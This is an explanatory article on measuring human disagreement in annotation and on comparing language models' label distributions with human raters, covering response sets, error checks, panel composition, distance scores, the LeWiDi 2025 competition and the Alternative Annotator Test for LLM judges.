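$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.4\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The column on the right gives the share of raters with each response set. The matrix gives the probability that a rater with a given set will click "toxic" (top row) or "not toxic" (bottom row). If the undecided raters tossed a coin instead, the last column of the matrix would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the recorded share for "toxic" would rise from 30 to 45 percent without any change in the raters' opinions.

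The recorded shares don't determine the response sets, no matter how many forced choices are collected. A result of 30 to 70 could also come from a second population, in which 70 percent of people accept only "not toxic" and nobody accepts both. The difference matters to a platform that removes comments if at least half of people could reasonably call them toxic. In the first population 60 percent accept "toxic", so the platform should remove the comment, but in the second only 30 percent do, so the comment should stay.

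Language models differ in how they resolve the same forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a model that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For judgments of whether summaries were fluent, the estimates ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models.

These differences explain why validation with forced choices could select a judge model that performed 31 percent worse than one chosen with response sets, but that figure depends on an assumption. The existing human ratings were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human response sets by trying a range of values for how often people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range on the models' behaviour, and the only way to find out whether people's ties fall within it is to ask them in a study.

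In these simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items was enough to correct the rest of the forced-choice data almost as well as if the matrix were known exactly. A simpler remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and define when raters should use it.

### Checking raters' reasons

Response sets also have errors, since a rater can include an option by mistake. The VariErr dataset of Weber-Genzel and colleagues offers a way to remove such mistakes without removing differences of opinion. Its four raters could choose several labels, gave a reason for each, and later reviewed everyone's reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepts their own reason for it during the review. They also report a peer check, which a reason passes if at least two of the other three raters accept it.

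The two checks can produce different human distributions from the same answers. In one item, the premise is that newspapers may charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost up to $5. Two raters chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. A third chose entailment, but all four raters later rejected the reason for it. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, and later rejected that reason, but two other raters accepted it.

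| Labels kept | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Those their own raters upheld | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Those that peers upheld | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Across the dataset, raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after raters withdrew their own mistakes and 0.69 after the check by peers. Deleting whatever most colleagues reject is bound to raise agreement, so the last figure doesn't necessarily mean better data. It will also delete sincere minority opinions. Peers rejected 92 reasons for "neutral" that the raters who wrote them still upheld, and the data don't show how many of those were mistakes. Relying on raters to reconsider their own answers is safer for estimating a distribution of opinion, which is presumably why Weber-Genzel and colleagues based their definition of error on it. However, a rater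 who misreads a sentence the same way twice will uphold the mistake.

The second round also supplies some of the repeated measurement needed to separate a rater's lasting opinions from slips, which is why *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses VariErr as its case study. But the method takes a lot of time for a sample of only four people. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four. ChaosNLI instead collected a hundred labels per item, without reasons. Automatic checks might reduce the work, but in 2024 GPT-4, the best of the automatic methods tested, was still worse than people at finding the errors.

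### Whose judgments count

A soft label estimates the distribution of opinions in the population the raters resemble, and researchers don't always say which population they mean. The choice of raters therefore partly determines the distribution a model has to match, just as the choice of reference group partly determines the model's percentile.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried to make this choice deliberately in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the United States each rate all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters judged harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. To compare groups reliably, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, formed from three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

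A panel balanced in this way doesn't represent the country. Of the 104 raters in the final analysis, 25 were white and 49 belonged to Generation Z. Suppose 30 percent of white raters and 50 percent of all others would call a reply unsafe. The panel's estimate would be about 45 percent, but the true figure for a population that is 60 percent white would be 38 percent. That gap is larger than the panel's standard error, and recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would not close it. Researchers who want a national figure have to weight the groups by their size in the population.

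Rater groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

A second part of DICES has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, each of whom rated only some of the conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, uses it as one of the human distributions that models must predict, with an average of 72 responses per question. If 70 percent of raters in one country and 30 percent in the other thought a reply unsafe, the pooled share would be 50 percent, and a model that predicted 50 percent would be 20 points off in each country. *SimBench* records each rater's country, age group, gender and education, so researchers can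 check for such errors.

Excluding raters after they finish changes the target again. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the original 123 raters for signs of careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These signs don't depend on whether a rater's opinions are popular. Removing raters because they disagree with the others is riskier, since it makes the remaining group look more united whether or not those removed were careless.

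*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) compared three ordinary language models with three diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once, as judges of other models' answers. To provide a human standard, six unpaid colleagues each compared 120 pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. One colleague's agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five, so the researchers excluded that person.

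In any group of six raters, one will agree least with the others. With 120 pairs, the agreement between two raters has a standard error of nearly 0.05. Averaging over several colleagues reduces this error, but chance could still explain part of the excluded rater's lower agreement. The excluded rater may also just have had a different idea of what counts as a tie. Among the remaining five, 63 percent of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and the raters did not have to explain their verdicts.

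Excluding the sixth rater also affects the comparison with people. The best judge, DiffusionGemma, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.32 with the five remaining raters. Each of those raters scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against the other four, so the model fell within the human range, but that range leaves out the rater most likely to have scored lowest. Casu and colleagues also repeated part of the ranking with all six raters, using only the pairs on which both the judge and the rater had picked a winner. DiffusionGemma stayed first, but the order of the models in the middle changed with the choice of human standard.

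## Measuring the distance between a model's answers and the human distribution

To compare a language model with a soft label, researchers need a distribution from the model as well. Each run of a model normally gives one answer, and researchers can turn answers into shares in several ways. The same model can look almost certain about a comment under one method and undecided under another.

### Getting a distribution from a model

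The most direct way to estimate a model's distribution of answers is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. If it answers "toxic" in seven runs out of ten, the estimate is 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". Ten runs are a small sample, so this estimate is rough, as it would be with a panel of ten people. The answers vary because a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, it gives nearly the same answer every time.

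Researchers can avoid this sampling error by labeling the options A, B and C and recording the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next token. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes this as standard practice, but notes that the probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is.

Another method is to ask the model how it expects people to answer, such as what percentage of raters would call a comment toxic. In a variant, the model writes 30 answers in a row, as if drawing them from the distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested these methods on a biased coin, where the correct distribution is known. Stated percentages and written sequences matched the coin's odds much better than token probabilities. The paper also describes a "knowledge-to-simulation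 gap", in which a model states a distribution correctly but does not reproduce it in its own answers.

The best method therefore depends on what the model is for. A platform that wants to send divisive comments to human moderators can use stated percentages. A company that wants to replace a panel of raters with repeated runs of a model needs the runs to vary as people's ratings do, and a good score for stated percentages doesn't show that they will.

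Researchers can also predict each rater's label separately and then combine the predictions. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a model ten of one rater's past labels and asked how that rater would label a new item. They repeated this for every rater of the item and counted the predicted labels. This works only if researchers know who rated the item and have other labels from the same people.

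Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model to state percentages with sampling its answers repeatedly, in 120 settings that varied the model, task and prompt. Stated percentages came closer to the raters' distribution in 92.5 percent of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98 percent on items that had strongly divided the raters. But they were better at identifying the majority label in only 28 percent of settings.

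Part of this difference comes from the question the models had to answer. In the sampling runs, Ni and colleagues asked for the label that people were most likely to choose. A model that correctly predicted a 60 to 40 split among raters should give the majority's label in all ten answers, which would then show no disagreement.

### What each score rewards

Suppose raters judge a comment on a three-point scale, and 60 percent choose "not toxic", 30 percent "somewhat toxic" and 10 percent "very toxic". The human distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Below, $p_k$ is the share of raters who chose label *k*, and $q_k$ is the model's share.

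**Manhattan distance** adds up the differences between the shares:

$$\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The L1 distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no label in common. If the human distribution over "not toxic", "somewhat toxic" and "very toxic" is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that answers (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) has a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, and a model that answers (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has a distance of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4. The second answer seems worse, because it shifts probability from "not toxic" to "very toxic", while the first shifts it only to "somewhat toxic".

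**Wasserstein distance** takes the order of the labels into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the number of steps it moves. To correct (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), 0.2 of the weight has to move one step down the scale, so the distance is 0.2. To correct (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the same weight has to move two steps, so the distance is 0.4. On a scale with *K* equally spaced labels, the formula is

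$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of people and of model answers at label *k* or below.

**Cross-entropy** is the average cost of the raters' labels, where a label costs more if the model thought it less likely:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k$$

The penalty for a label is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave one quarter, and infinite if it gave zero. A model does well if it gives some probability to every label that people choose, and very badly if it gives one of them a probability at or near zero.

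**Soft accuracy** is a measure that Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, adapted from remote sensing. Researchers there classify patches of satellite images that may be partly water and partly land. They treat each category as a fuzzy set, to which a patch can belong to some degree. For human labels, the degree is the share of people who chose the label, and soft accuracy adds up the overlap:

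$$\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

A score of 0.8 means that the model placed 80 percent of the human distribution correctly.

| Model's answer | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance | Cross-entropy (bits) | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.60 |
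| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0.73 |

A model that always gives the most common label, (1, 0, 0), gets a perfect score against the majority label, but it has the worst Manhattan distance in the table and infinite cross-entropy. Its Wasserstein distance is the same as that of a model that spreads its answers evenly and so conveys nothing about the comment. Majority scoring would also mark (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) wrong because its most common label differs from the majority label, even though it is the best of the imperfect answers by every measure that distinguishes between them.

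Cross-entropy can produce infinite scores. Researchers can avoid this by replacing each zero probability with a small number, but the score then depends on the number they choose. Always giving the most common human label scores about 4 bits when zeros are replaced with 0.001 and about 8 bits when they are replaced with 0.000001. Zeros are also common when researchers estimate a model's probabilities by repeated sampling, since a label that the model chooses 10 percent of the time will be missing from ten runs about a third of the time.

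Even without zeros, cross-entropy is hard to read because a perfect model scores above zero whenever people disagree. A perfect prediction scores 1 bit on an item where people split 50–50, which is worse than the 0.74 bits a model scores when it gives only 60 percent to a label everyone chose. Subtracting the perfect prediction's score from the model's score on each item fixes this, but scores can still be infinite.

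Cross-entropy can still be a good training objective. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two simple methods that use cross-entropy, one on the soft labels and the other on each rater's label separately, generally did best. In 23 of 26 comparisons, they did at least as well as training directly on the measure used in the test.

### Choosing among the scores

When each rater picks one label, soft accuracy is just one minus half the Manhattan distance, so both measures rank models identically. The advantage of soft accuracy is that it is easier to explain. It also extends to tasks where people can choose several labels, for which Kurniawan and colleagues use the soft micro F1 score:

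$$\frac{2\sum_{i,k}\min(p_{ik}, q_{ik})}{\sum_{i,k}(p_{ik} + q_{ik})}$$

The sums run over all items *i* and labels *k*. They compared soft accuracy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an established measure of how far two distributions lie from their average. The divergence runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, and they subtracted it from 1 so that higher scores are better. If people are split (0.5, 0.5) and the model predicts (0.2, 0.8), the resulting score is 0.93, while soft accuracy is 0.70. They proved that soft accuracy is never higher than this score.

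The difference was much larger on a collection of legal problems, for which practising lawyers chose one or more of 33 areas of law. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.985 on the Jensen–Shannon measure and 0.645 on soft micro F1. Most of the 33 areas are irrelevant to any given problem, and leaving them out raises the model's Jensen–Shannon score.

To find out which measure was best, Kurniawan and colleagues had 18 lawyers make about 1,200 comparisons between the outputs of differently trained models, choosing the more accurate output each time. They then checked how well each measure's scores correlated with the lawyers' preferences. For versions of RoBERTa, soft micro F1 had the highest correlation, 0.80, but the ordinary F1 score on majority labels was close behind at 0.79. For versions of the larger Llama 3, the Jensen–Shannon measure had the highest correlation, 0.54, compared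 with 0.34 for soft micro F1, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence for preferring either soft micro F1 or the Jensen–Shannon measure. Another limitation is that the output a lawyer judged more accurate may not be the one closer to the distribution of all lawyers' opinions.

To test whether a model can identify the items that divide people, some researchers correlate the variance of its predictions with the variance of the raters' labels. Ni and colleagues point out that this correlation can't replace a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If 40 percent of people call one comment toxic and 50 percent another, a model that predicts 10 and 20 percent correctly ranks the second comment as more divisive but is 30 points off on both. A model that predicts 80 percent where the true share is 20 percent matches the variance of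 the labels but gets the majority opinion wrong.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that a model can achieve a small distance from the human distribution on contested items by predicting close to 50 percent everywhere. The paper therefore also reports whether the model is most uncertain on the items that most divide people.

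Manhattan distance can also reward overconfidence when panels are small. Suppose 90 percent of people would call each of many comments toxic, and five raters label each one. All five will agree 59 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicts 90 percent will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.24 from the soft labels, while a model that predicts 100 percent will have a distance of 0.20 and appear better. Squared distance ranks them correctly, at 0.036 for the first model and 0.056 for the second, so it is worth reporting too. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it under the name soft Brier score.

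A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which tested whether models could reproduce a survey about 12 promotional offers, compared them with simple baselines. One predicts the overall distribution of human answers for every offer, and another predicts that all answers are equally common. Even if its distance is small, a model that does no better than the first baseline has shown no useful knowledge of how opinions differ between offers.

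### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

The largest recent comparison of systems for predicting disagreement is the 2025 edition of LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements. Leonardelli and colleagues supplied four datasets:

- about 7,000 replies that raters scored for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- about 19,000 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, whose replies raters marked as ironic or not
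- 500 pairs of questions that raters scored from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrased each other
- the 500 natural language inference items from VariErr, with the labels from the first round

Fifteen teams took part. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the distribution of labels for each item. In the individual-rater task, they predicted the label each named rater gave.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy for soft labels. The organisers dropped it because a 2024 analysis by Rizzi and colleagues found that it behaved counterintuitively and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance were more suitable for tasks with two labels. The organisers instead used Manhattan distance for irony, a multi-label version of it for inference, and Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales.

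The table gives the soft-label results of the three leading systems and two baselines. Lower scores are better.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Same distribution for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random answers | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

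Scores in different columns are not comparable because the largest possible Wasserstein distance is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale. Opt-ICL's error was about 15 percent of that maximum for sarcasm and 12 percent for paraphrase.

All three leading systems predicted individual raters' labels and added up the results. Opt-ICL, the overall winner, used a language model trained further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, and then on each competition dataset. Its prompt contained as many of the rater's past labels as possible. DeMeVa, by Ignatev and colleagues, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without further training. The third system, twinhter, used a much smaller model trained on pairs of a text and a rater.

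The gains over the baseline were largest for paraphrase and inference. In both datasets, the same four people rated every item, so systems could learn each person's habits from about 400 examples. One paraphrase rater gave a score of 0 much more often than the others, and DeMeVa's predictions reproduced this habit. In the individual-rater task, twinhter's error rate on inference was 12 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. These results show that systems can learn how four particular people label, which is different from predicting the opinions of a population. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people.

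For irony, with 506 raters, the gains over the baseline were small. The predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by an average of 21 percentage points for Opt-ICL and 26 for the baseline (half the Manhattan distance). But each item had only about five raters. If the true share is 70 percent, the share among five raters will be off by an average of 17 points from sampling error alone. In the individual-rater task, Opt-ICL was wrong 29 percent of the time and the baseline 32 percent, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

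Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but had divided people. In one exchange, a user recalls when a person could live for a day on a few small coins, and another replies, "How old are you?" The reply makes sense as a sincere question, but more than half of the raters called it ironic.

In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether more computation would help. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, state the distribution for each item ten times. Averaging the ten answers reduced the error on all four datasets, for example from 1.00 to 0.91 on sarcasm. They also had a second model grade the reasoning behind each answer and kept the best-graded one. This method often works in mathematics, but here it did no better than a single answer, with an error of 1.01.

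Always choosing the closest of the ten answers would have cut the sarcasm error to 0.51. A better grader probably could not reduce it that far, because the closest answer is sometimes closest only because it matches the random error in a small panel's labels.

### How well models reproduce disagreement

Reasoning models have improved greatly at tasks with checkable answers. In their main study, Ni and colleagues tested whether these models also predict disagreement better. They used DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in the same series, all from 2025. The developers of these models relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem. For comparison, Ni and colleagues used chat models built on the same base, whose training had rewarded answers that people preferred. The chat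 models answered either directly or after being told to reason step by step.

The models predicted how raters had judged hate speech, the quality of chatbot replies, and three kinds of emotion. Each task had a random set of 1,000 items and a divisive set of 200, on which between a third and a half of the raters disagreed with the majority. The reasoning models came closer to the human distribution than the chat models did in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons on the divisive items, but in 62 percent on the random items.

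The table shows, in percentage points, how far the stated percentages were from the raters' shares on the divisive items. The language models' figures are averages over five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the prompts contained no example items. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human-labelled items.

| Task | Chat models, direct | Chat models, step by step | DeepSeek-R1 series | ModernBERT |
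|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 27 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 | 15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 | 14 |

The R1 series did worse on all five tasks than the chat models that reasoned step by step, but better on four of them than the chat models that answered directly. Reasoning itself was not the problem, since the chat models did better on every task when they reasoned step by step. When the prompt included example items, the R1 series had the largest average error on four tasks.

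On these items, all the language models did worse on average than a constant prediction of 50 percent would have. The true shares lay between one third and two thirds, so that prediction would never have been more than 17 points off, while every average error for the language models was larger than that. Their answers strongly favored one side on items that had split the raters almost evenly.

To find a reason for the difference, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85 percent of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the rating guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning covered how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with one correct answer encourages a model to look for a single answer. But reading 40 items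 chosen because the models disagreed can't establish the cause.

Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87 percent of settings, but predicted the distribution of human labels on divisive items better in only 57 percent. Small models trained on human labels beat the best language models on most of the tasks, which suggests that collecting several labels per item is still worthwhile.

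Somewhat newer models also had trouble with emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance and neutral. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperatures.

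The four models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was between 0.45 and 0.59, where 0 is a perfect match. A version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection of comments averaged 0.30. The models were only slightly less certain when raters disagreed. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the raters' was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

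Much of the models' error was unrelated to disagreement among raters. On comments for which all raters had chosen the same emotion, the four models had divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of them chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often and "neutral" 12 to 14 points too rarely. All four did well on gratitude, which people tend to express in obvious words, and badly on realization, which readers have to infer from context.

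Making the answers more random did not eliminate the divergence. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554, though Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.547 to 0.454. Inoshita and colleagues stress that temperature adds variety to a single model's output, while people differ because they have different backgrounds and read the context differently. Statistical corrections learned from human labels reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for three models, but the most effective correction slightly increased Qwen's.

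Sampling error from such small panels makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The study also used repeated sampling, which had done worse than stated percentages in the tests by Ni and colleagues. All four models are small, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

If one model's answers vary too little or in the wrong way, researchers can pool several models. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same natural language inference instructions as human raters and treated each answer as coming from a separate participant. They varied the sampling settings, combined different sizes of one model family, and combined unrelated models. These groups could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they had their own idiosyncratic judgments and patterns of disagreement. The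 models' written explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style.

Pooling models' labels also brings rapidly diminishing returns, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, combined one label from each of 32 models on the ChaosNLI items. The combined labels matched the distribution of the hundred human raters about as closely as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people would.

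## Comparing a model with single raters and with panels

To find out whether a model could do its raters' work, a research team has to give the model and the raters the same test, because the team can't determine this from the model's distance from the human distribution. It can compare the model with one rater at a time to decide whether the model could replace that rater, or with panels of increasing size to find out how large a panel the model can match.

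Whether a team compares a model with single raters or with panels, it has to score the model and the people against the same labels. Suppose that on every yes-or-no item 80 percent of people give the more popular answer, and that the popular answer varies from item to item. Two random people then agree on 68 percent of items, but one person agrees with the majority of five others on 76.5 percent, because the majority gives the popular answer more often than a single person does. If the team scores a model against the majority but compares the result with how often pairs of people agree, a model that answers exactly like one random person will look more than eight points better than human. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* warns against this comparison.

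### The steps of the Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. In a leave-one-out comparison, researchers set aside each rater in turn and check whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The procedure needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

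Suppose four raters judge whether a comment is acceptable. A, B and C say yes, D says no, and the model says yes.

| Rater set aside | Remaining labels | Model's agreement | Rater's agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (yes) | yes, yes, no | 2/3 | 2/3 | tie |
| B (yes) | yes, yes, no | 2/3 | 2/3 | tie |
| C (yes) | yes, yes, no | 2/3 | 2/3 | tie |
| D (no) | yes, yes, yes | 1 | 0 | model better |

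When the model is compared with a rater, whichever has the higher agreement gets a point, and a tie gives both a point. On this comment the model gets a point against all four raters, and A, B and C get points against the model. If the model's answer had been no, it would have lost to A, B and C, with agreement of 1/3 against their 2/3, and tied with D at zero.

The researchers then average the points over all the items a rater labelled. For rater *j*, this gives two advantage probabilities: $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the two tie on 80, the model does better on 8, and the rater does better on 12. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.92.

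This model did slightly worse than the rater, but it is also much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues therefore subtract a cost allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the rater's figure. They suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled, such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the model's figure is reliably above the rater's reduced one:

$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

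Here *n* is the number of items, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in points. In the example, the denominator is 0.045. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is −3.6 and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the model wins against this rater. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is −1.3 and the p-value is 0.09, so the model does not win.

So a model can "win" against a rater who outperformed it more often than it outperformed the rater. Medical researchers call this kind of procedure a non-inferiority test. It can show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one, which is a weaker claim than saying it is better.

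Testing the model against many raters gives it many chances of a lucky win, so the researchers next make the standard stricter. They sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the *i*-th with

$$\frac{i}{m}\times\frac{0.05}{1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}}$$

With four raters, the thresholds are 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024. The researchers find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its threshold, and count it and all smaller ones as wins. If the p-values are 0.0003, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, three are below the usual 0.05, but only the first counts as a win after the correction.

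The winning rate is the share of raters the model beats after this correction. Calderon and colleagues accept the model as a replacement if the rate is at least 0.5. In the last example, the rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the model fails.

Counting how many people a model outscores can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with their average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

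To compare models with one another, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^f$ over all raters. The result, the average advantage probability, is the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater on a given item. Ties count in the model's favour, so a high score doesn't mean that the model usually did better than the rater. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.94 when labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, but pairs of human raters agreed on 86 percent of those labels, so most of that score must have come from ties.

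### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two could not process images, so only the other four were tested on tasks with pictures. The table shows results from prompts that included instructions but no example answers.

| Task | Raters | Allowance | Models that passed | Highest winning rate |
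|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Which of two chatbots did better | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
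| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Stars given in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Short descriptions of tangram shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.66 |

On eight of the ten tasks, at least one model passed. When the prompts included four labelled examples, two models also passed on summaries, in tests with three raters and 100 items at a time. No model passed on the chatbot comparison with any of the prompting methods.

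Results for a whole task could hide large differences within it. All four models passed on the colours of skin lesions but had trouble with their shape. In another task, all six models passed on whether replies to teenagers were sensitive, but all failed on four of the other nine questions about the same replies.

The outcome also depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues plotted the winning rates of four models against it. Below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset except the restaurant stars, while above 0.3 they passed in almost every case. The recommended values lie between these limits, where a small change can determine whether a model passes, so a report that a model passed is hard to interpret without the allowance.

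A pass is also not evidence of quality unless the raters were good. On the word-relations task, which had 16 possible labels, pairs of crowd workers agreed only 33 percent of the time, and GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority on 38 percent of items. In the chatbot comparison, it failed although it matched the majority on 68 percent. The allowance was larger there, but the model was compared with three experts, and most items had labels from only two of them.

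Simulations by Calderon and colleagues confirm that a model passes more easily when the raters are careless. A team could exploit this by recruiting poor raters, so the researchers ask teams to report how well their raters agreed. A model can also fail because the test used too few items. More items make each t-test more sensitive, so a model that fails with 50 items may pass with 150.

A lopsided distribution of labels can also allow a useless model to pass. The experts gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for consistency with the original article. Mistral 7B gave the top score about as often and passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole summary task had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A program that gave every summary the top score would also have passed, because it would have tied on nearly every item. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting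 each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is.

### The best possible judge and minority opinions

Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with discrete labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect average advantage probability of 1. If the rater set aside also gave that answer, the model and the rater tie. If the rater gave a different answer, setting that rater aside removes one vote for the rater's label and none for the majority's, so the model does better than the rater.

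For numerical ratings, the test uses squared errors, so the best possible answer is the average rating. Suppose four raters give a joke 1, 1, 5 and 5. A model that gives it a 3 is closer on average to any three of the raters than the fourth rater is, even though none of them gave it a 3.

The test therefore can't show that a model reproduces the human distribution. If 60 percent of a very large panel says yes on each item, a model that always says yes scores a perfect 1. A model that says yes 60 percent of the time, as people do, loses whenever it says no and the person set aside says yes. This happens on 24 percent of items, so the model scores 0.76. It can still pass the test, since people also score 0.76 against it, but it ranks below the model that always says yes.

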